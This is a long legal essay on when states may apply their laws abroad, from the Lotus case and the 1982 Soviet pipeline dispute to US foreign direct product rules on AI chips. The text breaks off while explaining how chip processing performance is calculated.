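# Extraterritorial jurisdiction over foreign AI developers, chip buyers and cloud customers

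## The legal grounds on which a state may regulate conduct abroad

Extraterritorial jurisdiction is a state's application of its own law to persons, things or conduct outside its territory. Competition authorities use it against foreign cartels, prosecutors against bribery and terrorism, and finance ministries against banks that deal with countries under sanctions. In recent years the United States, the European Union and China have also applied their laws to AI chips, models and computing services that companies make, sell or use in other countries. There is no general treaty on when this is lawful, so the rules come mostly from customary international law, which develops from what states do and what they accept from one another as lawful.

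Suppose a company in California designs a chip for training and running large AI models, and a factory in Taiwan makes it. A data-center operator installs the chip in Malaysia and rents out its computing time over the internet to a company in China. Malaysian law clearly applies to the data center, and Taiwanese law to the factory. But the United States may want to stop the rental because the chip's design is American, and China may have its own rules about where its companies send their data. All four governments can point to some link with the transaction. Whether a link is strong enough to support a rule is a separate question from what a government may do when someone breaks that rule.

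### Making, applying and enforcing law

Lawyers divide jurisdiction into three powers. Jurisdiction to prescribe is the power to make a rule that covers particular persons or conduct. Jurisdiction to adjudicate is the power to apply law to a person or thing, usually in court. Jurisdiction to enforce is the power to compel compliance, by acts such as arrest, seizure or inspection. *The Restatement and the Law of Jurisdiction* (Ryngaert, 2021) takes these definitions from the Restatement (Fourth), a 2018 summary of US foreign relations law by the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, professors and practitioners.

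A state may hold one of these powers and lack the others. The US Congress could pass a law against the Malaysian rental, but a US court could hear a case against the operator only if the operator had sufficient dealings with the United States, and US agents could not enter the data center to remove the chip without Malaysia's consent. Dodge (2023), in *How to Criticize U.S. Extraterritorial Jurisdiction (Part I)*, gives the example of the Helms-Burton Act of 1996, which lets US nationals sue anyone who "traffics" in property that Cuba confiscated from them. Congress meant the Act to keep foreign companies from investing in Cuba, but US courts have been unable to apply it to such companies because they found the companies lacked the "minimum contacts" with the United States that a court needs before it can judge a defendant.

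### The Lotus judgment and what replaced it

The leading case on making and enforcing law abroad is still the Lotus case, which arose from a collision at sea. On August 2, 1926, the French mail steamer Lotus struck the Turkish collier Boz-Kourt on the high seas and cut it in two, killing eight Turkish nationals. When the Lotus reached Constantinople, the Turkish authorities arrested its officer of the watch, Lieutenant Demons, and a criminal court sentenced him to eighty days in prison and a fine of 22 pounds. France argued that Turkey needed a rule of international law giving it jurisdiction over a Frenchman on a French ship. Turkey replied that it could prosecute him as long as no rule forbade it.

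In 1927 the Permanent Court of International Justice, the forerunner of the International Court of Justice, sided with Turkey. The judges wrote that a state "may not exercise its power in any form in the territory of another State" unless custom or a treaty allows it. Within its own territory, however, they held that a state has "a wide measure of discretion" to apply its laws and courts to events abroad. Turkey had respected the ban because it arrested Demons in a Turkish port. The judges also had a narrower reason. The deaths occurred on the Turkish ship, which they treated like Turkish territory, so the offence had taken effect in Turkey even though Demons was on a French ship. Loder, in *Dissenting Opinion by M. Loder*, objected to the wider reasoning, under which a state may do anything that no treaty or custom forbids.

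The law on states' power to make rules has since moved towards Loder's view. Ryngaert (2022), in *National Jurisdiction and International Law*, traces the change to a 1935 draft convention on criminal jurisdiction by Harvard scholars, which would have let a state act only on a listed ground. The draft never became a treaty, but states that defend the reach of their laws now typically cite one of its grounds. Treaties on the law of the sea have also reversed the result in Lotus itself. After a collision on the high seas, only the ship's flag state or the accused officer's own state may prosecute, so today France would try Demons. The Restatement (Fourth) states the modern requirement more generally, as a "genuine connection" between the state and whatever it seeks to regulate. Ryngaert notes that this wording leaves room for new kinds of link if enough states accept them, and leaves unclear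 whether a very weak link on a familiar ground is enough. Many of the disputes over AI chips arise from that uncertainty.

A state still may not enforce its laws in another state's territory without that state's consent. The UN Security Council condemned Israel's abduction of the Nazi official Adolf Eichmann from Argentina in 1960, and Ryngaert finds too little state practice to support an exception even for the gravest crimes. States sometimes break the rule and benefit. US agents had a Mexican doctor, Humberto Alvarez Machain, abducted from Mexico over the murder of an American agent, and in 1992 the US Supreme Court allowed his trial to proceed. Without consent, a government that respects the rule must either wait until the person travels or act against whatever property and subsidiaries it can find in its own territory.

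### Six accepted grounds

*Extraterritoriality's Empire* (Criddle, 2024) collects the Restatement's wording of the six grounds on which a state may prescribe law. The AI examples below are illustrations, except for the US rule on engineers, which dates from October 2022.

| Ground | What links the state to the conduct | AI example |
|---|---|---|
| Territory | The person, property or conduct is inside the state | Malaysia sets electricity rules for a data center on its soil |
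| Effects principle | Conduct abroad has a substantial effect inside the state | The EU fines foreign chipmakers that fix the prices European buyers pay |
| Nationality principle | The state's own citizens or companies act abroad | The United States forbids its engineers to help certain chip plants in China |
| Passive personality | Conduct abroad harms the state's nationals | France prosecutes a foreigner who uses a cloned voice to defraud French tourists in Asia |
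| Protective principle | Foreigners abroad direct their conduct against the state's security or another fundamental interest | Japan prosecutes foreigners who send an AI agent to break into its defense ministry's network |
| Universal jurisdiction | No link, because the offence concerns every state | Any state tries a commander who used AI targeting software to commit genocide |

Most problems arise at the limits of these grounds. Territorial jurisdiction is broad because most states claim it when even one element of an offence takes place at home. If someone in Kazakhstan shoots across the border and kills a person in Russia, both states may prosecute. The effects principle, which developed in competition law, goes further and allows a state to regulate conduct even when no element takes place at home, provided the effect there is substantial.

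Nationality gives a state only limited authority over companies abroad, because a company has the nationality of the place where it is incorporated, whoever owns it. A Californian firm's subsidiary incorporated in Malaysia is therefore Malaysian. Some US sanctions still cover foreign companies under American control. *Secondary Sanctions* (Ruys and Ryngaert, 2020) treats this as an improper use of the nationality principle, and several European courts have refused to give effect to this extended coverage in contract disputes.

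The protective principle is perhaps the most tempting ground for regulating AI abroad, because governments often describe advanced models and chips as matters of national security. Ryngaert warns that it is no "blank check". The threat must be one an outsider could verify, or the measure must at least be proportionate to it. In practice, most states use universal jurisdiction only once a suspect has entered their territory.

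None of the grounds outranks the others, so several states may have jurisdiction over the same act. A state with a claim based on nationality need not give way to the state where the act took place. Comity, the restraint that one state's courts or officials show out of respect for another state's interests and laws, can reduce conflicts between these claims, but Ryngaert agrees with the Restatement that customary international law does not require a state to weigh foreign interests case by case. In the chip example, Malaysia could permit the rental, China could regulate its own company's part in it, and the United States could forbid it if it had a ground for jurisdiction.

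Non-Western states also use these grounds. Dodge shows that China's criminal law uses all six, although China's foreign ministry attacked American "long-arm jurisdiction" in a February 2023 report. China's Anti-Monopoly Law also covers conduct abroad that restricts competition in the Chinese market, and in 2014 China blocked an alliance of three European shipping companies because of its possible effects on that market.

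Criddle thinks the six grounds allow states to regulate too much conduct abroad. He argues that every people has a right to choose the laws that govern it, and that a foreign state violates this right when it imposes rules the people has not accepted, even if one of the grounds is present. His examples include EU rules on how Silicon Valley companies deploy AI. Under his view, a state could still regulate its own citizens abroad and apply norms that the other people had already endorsed, for instance in a treaty. Criddle presents this proposal to change how lawyers judge such laws as a challenge to conventional wisdom, and it is contrary to the practice of the large powers.

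### Commanding foreigners and withholding access

A state can command foreigners and punish disobedience with fines, forfeiture or prison. It can also leave them free to act but refuse them something at home, such as entry, a loan, a government contract or a shipment of goods. Ruys and Ryngaert argue that the law of jurisdiction constrains commands but, in principle, not refusals. Unless a treaty provides otherwise, no foreigner is entitled to enter another state's territory, sell in its markets or use its banks. Access is a privilege, which the state may withdraw because of something the foreigner did abroad.

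States regularly deny access to their ports or markets because of conduct abroad. They turn away ships that fished illegally on the high seas. In 2017 the United Arab Emirates, Bahrain and Saudi Arabia closed their ports to every vessel travelling to or from Qatar, whatever its flag. When the Arab League blacklisted foreign firms for trading with Israel, the United States passed laws to counter the boycott but did not call it a breach of international law.

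The refusal may be worse for the firm than a fine. Most international energy contracts are in dollars, so a foreign bank that loses its account at an American bank loses much of that business. The threat alone leads firms to drop even dealings that the sanctions allow. Ruys, Ryngaert and Rodríguez Silvestre (2025), in *The Cambridge Handbook of Secondary Sanctions and International Law*, observe that states in control of key points in the world's financial and technological networks hold "massive extraterritorial power" over everyone else who uses them. Advanced chips are one of these key points. The legal distinction between command and refusal therefore determines which measures need a genuine connection, but it indicates very little about how much pressure they exert.

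In *How to Criticize U.S. Extraterritorial Jurisdiction (Part II)*, on the Transnational Litigation Blog, Dodge accepts that most US sanctions are lawful refusals of access. He objects to penalties on foreigners whose only tie to the United States is that a payment cleared through an American bank. In 2019 US prosecutors charged Halkbank, a Turkish state-owned bank that had acted outside the United States, with helping Iran evade sanctions on about $20 billion of oil and gas money. Dodge finds that only the effects principle, of the six grounds for jurisdiction, comes close to supporting the prosecution. He thinks it fails because a payment that begins and ends abroad does not disrupt the American financial system merely by passing through it. On his view, the United States could have shut Halkbank out of American banks but had no right to prosecute it for the transfers.

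In 2016, however, Judge Richard Berman, ruling in New York on charges against the gold trader Reza Zarrab, held that a transfer through a US bank exports a service from the United States, which makes the link territorial. Foreign governments have also protested rather little. When the French bank BNP Paribas agreed in 2014 to pay $8.9 billion over sanctions violations, France's president complained that the sum was disproportionate. Ruys and Ryngaert find similarly limited protest elsewhere, though they see a firmer European attitude since 2018. Because customary international law depends on how states react, limited protest weakens the claim that it forbids such jurisdiction.

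The Halkbank case did not resolve the matter. In October 2025 the US Supreme Court let the prosecution proceed, but the bank argued there that a state-owned entity is immune. The Trump administration then reached a deal with the bank, and Judge Berman dismissed the indictment on June 17, 2026, according to Cyprus Mail's *Judge dismisses US criminal indictment of Turkey's Halkbank* (2026). The bank paid nothing and admitted no crime, though it accepted a monitor and a ban on transactions that benefit Iran.

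The same distinction applies to the chip in Malaysia. The United States withholds access if it bars American companies from supplying the operator, but if it fines the operator for renting to a Chinese customer, it issues a command and needs a genuine connection to what it regulates.

### The American presumption against reach abroad

US courts add a limit by presuming that a federal statute covers only conduct inside the country unless Congress has clearly indicated otherwise. *The Presumption Against Extraterritoriality in Two Steps* (Dodge, 2016) describes how the Supreme Court applied this presumption in *Morrison v. National Australia Bank* (2010), a securities fraud case. The justices first looked for a clear sign that the statute applied abroad and found none. They then asked whether applying the statute in this case would be domestic or extraterritorial. Before *Morrison*, according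 to *Extraterritorial Effects of State Law* (2012), lower courts applied the statute more broadly, whenever either the wrongful conduct or a substantial effect of it occurred in the United States.

Parts of a single statute can differ in geographic reach. In *RJR Nabisco v. European Community* (2016), European governments sued over cigarette trafficking under RICO, the US law against racketeering. The US Supreme Court held that RICO's criminal provisions extend abroad as far as the underlying offences do. The Transnational Litigation Blog's *A Primer on Extraterritoriality* explains that they do so because some of those offences expressly cover foreign conduct. But the Court did not let private parties sue over injuries abroad, even when an American company had caused them from within the United States. *RJR Nabisco and the Runaway Canon* criticizes the ruling as a way for judges to override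 Congress.

The presumption against extraterritoriality gives foreign AI companies only modest protection. It is a presumption about what Congress intended, and Ryngaert points out that US courts must follow a clear statute even when it conflicts with international law. Export controls tend to be clear about applying abroad because they explicitly cover foreign transactions.

### How an export license works

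Export controls require a seller to get permission before sending certain goods, software or technical knowledge to certain countries or buyers, or for certain uses. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs the controls on items with both civil and military uses under the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). A seller checks whether the rules list the item and whether the destination, buyer or intended use requires a license. If a license is required, the seller applies to BIS, stating what it is selling, to whom and for what purpose. BIS can approve the sale, refuse it or attach conditions. It also keeps the Entity List, which names parties that nobody may supply with controlled items without a license.

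The United States can regulate goods leaving its soil on the basis of territory. Dodge reaches the same conclusion about the Entity List, so far as it stops exports from the United States. The legal basis is harder to establish for a reexport, the shipment of a controlled item from one foreign country to another. Ruys and Ryngaert hold that goods have no nationality, and that an American part built into a Dutch factory's product has become Dutch for this purpose. They allow one exception, where the original license came with an undertaking about the end user, such as a promise not to sell to Iran, because the buyer has then accepted the restriction as a condition of access.

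US rules can cover goods that were never in the United States. A de minimis rule applies to a foreign-made product when controlled American content exceeds a set share of its value, which is 10 percent for some reexports to Iran. A foreign direct product rule (FDPR) can cover a product with no American parts because its maker used American technology, software or equipment, though lawyers dispute whether that is a genuine connection. The Taiwanese chip could fall under such a rule on its way to Malaysia. The Chinese customer, however, only buys computing time on a machine that stays where it is, so a license system that follows shipments has to reach that rental another way, for instance through conditions on the operator that bought the chip.

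## The 1982 Soviet pipeline controls and the case for restraint

The United States has controlled some foreign products made with American technology since 1959. In 1982 it extended these controls to European companies supplying equipment for a Soviet gas pipeline, and its allies protested that the extension was illegal. The dispute lasted less than five months but produced an unusually full set of legal arguments about extraterritorial jurisdiction, including a Dutch judgment that tested three of the six grounds for it.

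### From the June extension to the November withdrawal

The pipeline was to bring gas from Siberia to Western Europe. In December 1981 Poland's government imposed martial law to suppress the trade union Solidarity. President Reagan held Moscow responsible and on December 30 restricted exports of equipment for the pipeline. On June 18, 1982, he extended the restrictions to equipment made abroad by subsidiaries of American companies and by independent foreign companies using American technology they had licensed. The rules applied even to contracts signed before the controls existed. According to *The Reagan Pipeline Sanctions* (2016), some of the administration's own lawyers thought the legal basis insufficient, though theirs was a minority view.

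In August the European Communities, the forerunner of the European Union, sent Washington a legal protest, *Comments on the U.S. Regulations Concerning Trade with the U.S.S.R* (1982). Citing the International Court of Justice's 1970 Barcelona Traction judgment, they argued that a French subsidiary was French whoever owned it. They added that goods and technology have no nationality. Some European companies had promised in their licensing agreements to follow US export rules, but the Communities denied that a private contract could give a government jurisdiction or stop another government from objecting. Ruys and Ryngaert take a less strict view and make an exception for such promises.

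The protest also used Washington's own policy against it. The American laws against the Arab boycott of Israel rested on the principle that foreign governments should not enlist American companies in their foreign policy, but the pipeline rules enlisted European companies in America's by direct prohibition.

European governments then ordered their companies to deliver. Britain's trade secretary used the Protection of Trading Interests Act 1980 to forbid four companies, including John Brown Engineering in Scotland, from complying with the American controls. France requisitioned compressors from Dresser France, a French company that Dresser Industries of Dallas owned through a Liechtenstein company. Dresser France had contracted to supply 21 compressors, using technology licensed from its American parent in 1976. Its employees faced civil and criminal penalties under French law if they refused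 to deliver, but complying with the French order would get its parent company into trouble with the American government.

*Dresser Industries* (Appleton, 1984) describes how quickly the penalties followed. On August 26 a Soviet ship left for Riga with three compressors. Two hours later the US Commerce Department asked for an order cutting Dresser France off from all American exports, and obtained it the same day. Twelve days later the department narrowed the order to oil and gas equipment and technology. By early October it had issued similar orders against the French contractor Creusot-Loire, Nuovo Pignone of Italy, John Brown of Scotland, and two German companies, AEG-Kanis and Mannesmann. Nuovo Pignone and John Brown had shipped turbines with General Electric rotors. In the German case, the rotors came from a manufacturer licensed by General Electric.

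The June rules applied to foreign companies, but American officials could enforce them without going to Europe, by denying violators access to American goods. This penalty hurt companies that needed American parts, but it could not bring back equipment that had already been shipped.

Dresser and its French subsidiary asked a federal court in Washington to suspend the order. The administration replied that the judges should look at "substance over mere formality". An American group controlled Dresser France, and the group's president had the authority to tell it to obey either government. The administration also accused Dresser of encouraging the French requisition that the company now offered as an excuse. The court twice refused interim relief without deciding whether the United States had jurisdiction. On November 13 Reagan lifted the controls, which made the case moot.

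It is hard to say how much the legal protest contributed to the withdrawal. *Managing Extraterritorial Jurisdiction Problems* (Small 1988), by a former State Department lawyer, gives the official reason, that Washington had reached a better understanding with its allies on trade with the Soviet bloc. Appleton calls the controls an "overwhelming failure" because suppliers shipped anyway. Both explanations are plausible, and under either one Washington could have withdrawn the controls without accepting that it had broken international law. In 1985 Congress renewed the export statute and kept its foreign reach, despite further European complaints.

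Governments also cannot count on companies to resist American pressure as they did in 1982. *Limits on the Extraterritoriality of United States Export Control and Sanctions Legislation* (Voetelink, 2022) describes how the threat of American sanctions alone led the Dutch-Swiss company Allseas to stop laying Nord Stream 2, another Russian gas pipeline, almost immediately.

### The Hague court's judgment in Sensor

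The American courts avoided the question of jurisdiction, but a Dutch court had to answer it. Sensor Nederland, a Dutch company with an American parent in Houston, had agreed to sell geophones to a French company for delivery to the Soviet Union. Geophones detect vibrations in the ground and help prospectors find oil and gas. Sensor refused to deliver them because of the American embargo, and the buyer sued. The judgment of September 17, 1982, is reported as *Compagnie Européenne des Pétroles SA v. Sensor Nederland BV* (1992).

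Dutch law governed the contract, but a Dutch judge could still give effect to a foreign rule if it was closely enough linked to the case. The court therefore asked whether international law allowed the United States to make the American rule.

The nationality principle did not justify US jurisdiction over Sensor because the company was incorporated and had its registered office in the Netherlands. A 1956 treaty between the United States and the Netherlands also recognized companies formed under Dutch law as Dutch.

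The court accepted that the protective principle covers threats to a state's security or creditworthiness. But the United States had imposed the embargo to punish Soviet conduct in Poland, and the court held that this foreign-policy aim fell outside the principle. This was hard to contest because, as the European Communities observed, the Commerce Department had issued the rules under the statute's section on foreign policy and not the neighboring section on national security.

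On the effects principle, the court could not see how a Dutch company's export of non-American goods to the Soviet Union would have a direct and unlawful effect inside the United States. Any harm to American interests would come later and indirectly, if Soviet gas revenue grew and the Soviet government used the money in ways the US government opposed.

The court ordered Sensor to deliver. Its reasoning has influenced lawyers well beyond the Netherlands, but the judgment came from a district court in urgent proceedings and concerned goods with no American content. In Small's view, probably none of the companies the United States penalized was in that position, because each case involved American parts or technology. The judgment is therefore strong authority against control based only on a parent company's nationality, but weaker authority against control based on American technology, which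 is the basis of the modern US rule on chips made abroad.

### Comity in American courts

The Europeans also argued that even if Washington had some ground for jurisdiction, it should have weighed European interests before using it. American judges had already begun to weigh foreign interests in this way, under the name of comity.

In *Timberlane Lumber Co. v. Bank of America* (1976), an Oregon timber company claimed that the bank and others had conspired in Honduras to shut down its business there and so keep it from exporting lumber to the United States. In older cases, courts mainly asked whether the conduct affected American commerce. Judge Choy of the federal appeals court in San Francisco thought this test was too crude because it ignored other countries' interests. He wrote that courts should also ask whether American interests were strong enough, compared with those of other nations,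 to justify applying American law. They should consider the degree of conflict with foreign law, the nationality of the parties, where the main effects fell, whether the defendants meant to harm American commerce, and whether a judgment could secure compliance. When the case came back in 1984, the appeals court weighed these factors and ruled that American courts should not hear it.

The Third Restatement, which the American Law Institute published in 1987, turned a similar list into a general rule. Under section 403, a state may not exercise jurisdiction, even on a recognized ground, when doing so would be unreasonable. If two states have reasonable claims but issue conflicting commands, each should weigh the other's interest against its own and give way if the other's is clearly greater. The Restatement presented reasonableness as a requirement of international law as well as American law.

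By then another appeals court had attacked the whole method of balancing national interests. Laker Airways, a bankrupt British budget carrier, sued American and European airlines in Washington, alleging that they had conspired to destroy it. Several of the defendants asked the English courts to stop the lawsuit. In *Laker Airways v. Sabena* (1984), Judge Wilkey upheld an order forbidding other airlines to do the same. He argued that whether Britain's policy on air travel matters more than America's policy on competition is a political question, which American judges have neither the training nor the authority to decide. He added that a court created by one country's constitution is not neutral, and that courts claiming to balance interests almost never deferred to the other country when a serious American interest was at stake.

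Small shows why American officials also saw balancing as one-sided. Britain argued that either country's law should govern air traffic between them only as far as both had agreed. This seemingly neutral rule favored Britain, because without an agreement its permissive approach would have applied automatically, including to American passengers. From the opposite direction, Brilmayer (1988), in *The Extraterritorial Application of American Law*, points out that it was unclear what entitled judges to narrow a statute for the sake of comity, and that the guidelines for doing so were very vague.

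The US Supreme Court narrowed the doctrine in *Hartford Fire Insurance v. California* (1993). London reinsurers had allegedly conspired to limit the kinds of liability insurance available in the United States. They said that British law permitted their conduct and that Parliament regulated them under its own scheme. The majority found no "true conflict", because British law did not require what American law forbade, so the reinsurers could have obeyed both. It did not weigh the other factors. Justice Scalia, dissenting, applied section 403 and concluded that applying American law would be unreasonable, since the conduct took place mainly in Britain, the defendants were British, and Britain already regulated the business heavily.

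Eleven years later the Court brought reasonableness back in a different form. In *F. Hoffmann-La Roche v. Empagran* (2004), vitamin makers had fixed prices worldwide, and buyers who had purchased vitamins abroad wanted to sue in an American court. Because the statute was ambiguous, the Court assumed that Congress did not want to interfere unreasonably with other countries' authority, and read the statute to exclude harm suffered abroad independently of any effect on American prices. But it refused to let judges weigh foreign interests case by case, which it considered too complex to be workable.

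The Fourth Restatement of 2018 follows this approach in section 405, which says courts may interpret a federal statute to include further limits on its reach as a matter of comity. Reasonableness has thus become a way of finding out what Congress meant. The change makes judges more predictable, but years before *Empagran*, Brilmayer warned that when a statute is silent, judges tend to choose the result they think just and then attribute it to Congress.

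### Duty or courtesy

There is a serious argument that restraint is a legal duty. If no state ever has to yield, a company can receive contradictory orders that are all lawful, and a country's right to run its own economy offers little protection against a larger country that claims wider jurisdiction. The Second Restatement of 1965 had already said that international law requires states whose rules conflict to consider, in good faith, moderating their enforcement. Some governments have taken a similar position. When Sweden restricted investment in South Africa by Swedish companies and the subsidiaries they controlled, its government said that international law did not let a state coerce its own subjects into breaking the law of the country where they were.

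However, restraint establishes a rule of customary international law only if states hold back because they believe the law obliges them to. Most restraint has simpler explanations, such as a wish to keep allies or protect exports. American courts also largely invented case-by-case balancing. Even the European Communities, which had good reason to call it an international duty, argued for it in the part of their protest that dealt with US law. Under international law, they argued that the United States had no basis for jurisdiction at all.

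The second argument is stronger on the present evidence. A state must have a genuine connection to what it regulates and may not enforce its rules abroad, but any further restraint is a courtesy, with one possible exception. The Swedish statement supports a narrow duty not to order people to break the law of the place where they are. That duty would have helped Dresser France, which was under a French order to deliver, but it would not help a company whose government merely allows the sale.

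### A Dutch toolmaker under section 403

Companies in the second position are common in the chip industry. Suppose a Dutch company has sold a chipmaking machine to a factory in China that makes AI chips. The machine contains some American technology. The US government orders the company to stop servicing it because the chips may help the Chinese armed forces. Dutch engineers would do the work in China under an existing contract, and Dutch law allows them to. The table applies section 403's eight factors to this hypothetical case.

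| Factor | For the American order | Against it |
|---|---|---|
| Territory and effects | The chips could strengthen a military rival | All the work takes place outside the United States, and the effect is indirect |
| Connections to the people involved | The order is meant to protect Americans | The company and its engineers are Dutch |
| Importance of the regulation, and its acceptance elsewhere | Washington sees a security threat, and the Netherlands also controls chipmaking machines | The Netherlands has chosen to allow this service |
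| Justified expectations | The company knew that US controls can follow US technology | The contract is older than the order |
| Importance to the international system | The order may slow a military buildup | Customers may stop trusting suppliers that a third country can command |
| Traditions of the international system | States have long controlled reexports of their goods | Europe rejected control based on technology in 1982 |
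| Other states' interest in regulating | The Netherlands may share some of the concern | The Netherlands governs its exporters, and China governs work in its factories |
| Likelihood of conflict | The company can obey everyone by staying at home | China or the Netherlands could order it to carry out the contract |

Territory, nationality and the contract favor leaving the decision to the Netherlands. The importance of the regulation favors Washington if its fears are well founded, and the absence of conflicting commands also favors Washington for now. Section 403 has no rule for weighing Dutch contracts against American security. An American judge who defers to the president on military threats could uphold the order, and a Dutch judge considering the same factors could find it plainly unreasonable. A court applying *Hartford Fire* would settle the matter much faster, because obeying Washington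 breaks no Dutch law, but it would ignore most of the factors in the table.

The tradition factor is also less settled than it was in 1982. The Transnational Litigation Blog notes that the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan did not protest when the United States applied its 2022 chip controls to foreign companies. If governments continue to accept such controls, the American order will be easier to defend, despite the European Communities' objections to the pipeline controls.

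A small change in the facts could make the balancing unnecessary. If one of the engineers were American, Washington could use the nationality principle to forbid that person to help. If the repair needed a part from California, Washington could block the part's export. Both measures have a firmer legal basis than an order to the Dutch company, and either might stop the repair.

### Why export agencies rarely face the test

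The toolmaker would probably never get an American judge to consider the table. Judges use comity mainly to resolve doubts about what a statute means, and Congress has left little doubt about export controls. In 1977 it authorized controls on goods of any origin if the exporter was "subject to the jurisdiction of the United States", and the committee report said this language was meant to cover foreign subsidiaries. *The Extraterritorial Reach of US Export Control Law* (Voetelink 2023) finds that current law also covers reexports clearly enough to satisfy American courts.

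Limits on court review also protect the agency. The European Communities warned in 1982 that American courts might be unable to review the substance of the pipeline rules. The current rules rest on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which exempts most decisions made under it from the statute ordinarily used to challenge federal agencies. A company can still argue that officials violated the Constitution or exceeded the powers Congress gave them, but neither argument gives a judge a reason to weigh Dutch interests against American ones.

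A company that does sue may also run out of time before a court rules on jurisdiction, as Dresser did. To have an order suspended at the start of a case, the company must show, among other things, that it is likely to win and that it will suffer harm that a later judgment could not repair. The court can refuse on those grounds and leave the question of jurisdiction for a trial that may never take place. Meanwhile the company remains cut off from American parts, and applying for a license or settling with the agency will often look cheaper than continuing the suit.

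For these reasons, the European Communities asked American officials to weigh foreign interests when they wrote the rules. Under the export statute of the time, the president already had to consider how other countries would react and try negotiation. After the dispute, Small reports, the government accepted a narrower scope for new sanctions under its emergency powers, though it kept some control over reexports to countries such as South Africa and Syria. Voetelink suspects that officials also learned to justify such controls differently. They have based each recent extension of control over foreign-made goods at least partly on national security, so these controls, unlike the pipeline rules, have a claim under the protective principle.

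## US control of AI chips made abroad

When the United States tightened its controls on AI chips in October 2022, American factories made 12 percent of the world's semiconductors and none of the most advanced ones, according to *The United States Announces Export Controls* (2023). A ban on shipments from American ports would have left Chinese companies free to buy from Taiwan and South Korea. But every high-end chip depended at some point on American technology, such as design software or factory equipment. The foreign direct product rule makes that dependence grounds for requiring an American license.

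### What brings a foreign product under the rule

The rule has several versions, each with its own conditions. *Out of Control* (Teter, 2026) sorts these conditions into three tests, all of which a product must meet to be covered: what the product is, which American technology went into making it, and where or to whom it is going.

Most versions cover only products on the Commerce Control List, BIS's catalog of sensitive goods, software and technology. Products not on the list, including most consumer goods, are classified as EAR99 and normally need no license.

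A product meets the technology test if specified American technology or software was used to make it, for example to design a chip. It also meets the test if that technology was used to build the factory or one of its "major components", meaning any equipment essential to production, including testing equipment. A single machine can therefore bring everything a production line makes under the rule. The machine can come from a Dutch or Japanese company, as long as that company used the American technology to build it.

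The destination test may be based on a country, a company or a use, and it often depends on what the seller knows about the buyer. A product that meets all three tests is "subject to the EAR", so BIS can regulate it. Further rules about destinations and buyers determine whether a particular sale needs a license.

The de minimis rule, by contrast, depends on how much of a product's value comes from controlled American parts or software. The limit is usually 25 percent, or 10 percent for embargoed countries such as Iran. If a Taiwanese company builds a $200,000 server with $30,000 of controlled American parts, the share is 15 percent, so the rule would cover the server if it were shipped to Iran but not if it were shipped to a country with the 25 percent limit. Voetelink notes that there is no minimum for some sensitive components.

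A manufacturer can avoid the de minimis rule by buying its parts elsewhere, but avoiding the foreign direct product rule is much harder because the manufacturer would have to replace its design software and factory equipment.

### From Cold War goods to disk drives

The first version dates from 1959 and was narrow on all three tests. Since 1996, it has covered a foreign product only if the United States controls both the product and the American technology behind it for national security reasons, and the product is going to a listed country. The technology must also be of a kind that Americans may export only after the recipient assures them in writing that it will not pass the technology on to those countries. A foreign manufacturer covered by this version has therefore usually accepted some restriction in advance. BIS later added versions for satellites and less sensitive military goods,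 and these caused little controversy.

BIS extended the rule twice in 2020 because of Huawei, the Chinese maker of phones and telecommunications networks. BIS had put Huawei and 68 of its foreign affiliates on the Entity List in May 2019, but factories outside the United States could still use American tools to make chips for Huawei. In May 2020, BIS extended the rule to certain foreign products that Huawei or a listed affiliate had developed or produced. Huawei could still buy chips designed by other companies, so in August BIS extended the rule to any deal in which Huawei was the buyer, the end user or another party. This version covered even EAR99 goods if they were made with the specified technology, which almost eliminated the product test for sales to Huawei.

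The case against Seagate, a hard disk drive maker incorporated in Ireland, shows how far this version reaches. As Teter describes it, Seagate used machines in Singapore to coat the surfaces of its disks. The drives were EAR99 goods, and Seagate needed no license to send the machines to Singapore. But the machines were a direct product of American technology covered by the Huawei rule, so Seagate broke American law when it sold the drives to Huawei. In April 2023 BIS announced a $300 million penalty, the largest it had imposed in a standalone administrative case.

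Seagate settled, so no court ruled on whether BIS had the power to do this. The case also doesn't show that BIS could collect from a company anywhere, because BIS penalized Seagate Technology LLC, the group's American operating company, which had a large business in the United States to protect. Teter points out that BIS might struggle to enforce the rule against a foreign factory that already has the machines it needs and owns nothing in the United States.

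### The advanced-computing rule

On October 7, 2022, BIS applied the same method to a whole class of technology. Its new advanced-computing rule covered powerful chips, and computers containing them, if they were the direct product of specified American technology and were going to China. It also covered manufacturing technology that a company headquartered in China had developed for such a chip, so a Chinese designer could not simply send its plans to a factory in Taiwan. BIS issued a separate rule for supercomputers in China and extended its Entity List rule to 28 more Chinese organizations.

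The advanced-computing rule has a real product test, unlike the Huawei rule. But it is broader in that it applies to every buyer in China, whether or not BIS suspects that buyer of anything.

Chinese companies could still try to buy through subsidiaries in other countries. Since November 17, 2023, the Bureau of Industry and Security has therefore required a license to sell these chips to any company whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China, wherever the buyer is located. Its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (January 2025) extended the advanced-computing rule worldwide, as part of a plan to license AI chips in every country.

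The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce this plan, known as the AI Diffusion Rule. The plan had also moved some older requirements to new places in the regulations, so companies were unsure whether those requirements still applied. A year later, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) settled the question for Chinese-owned buyers by confirming that they needed a license (Crowell & Moring, *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities*, 2026). In the same guidance, BIS (2026) allowed data-center operators acting in good faith to keep using the chips they had until further notice.

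BIS formally rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule in November 2026, but Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that BIS kept the worldwide scope of the advanced-computing rule. An advanced chip made in Taiwan with American technology is therefore subject to the EAR even if a Japanese company sells it to a German one.

American controls can also affect people who use Chinese chips. In May 2025 BIS warned that using such chips, including certain Huawei Ascend models, could violate American law and lead to fines or imprisonment, as Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS to Rescind Rule on Export Controls for AI Chips* reports. BIS reasoned that Huawei's suppliers had probably made the chips with American technology and without the necessary license, so anyone who knowingly used them could share in the violation.

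### Reselling an accelerator from Taiwan

Suppose a Taiwanese factory makes an accelerator, a chip designed for AI calculations in data centers. It performs 1,000 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, roughly the performance of Nvidia's H100. BIS measures such a chip by its total processing performance (TPP), which is the number of operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of each operation:

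1,000 × 16 = 16,000

Many chips work faster on shorter numbers. If this chip performs 2,000 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, the result is again 16,000. Multiplying by bit length stops a manufacturer from making a chip look weaker or stronger by quoting its speed at a different precision. When the results differ across precisions, the highest one counts.

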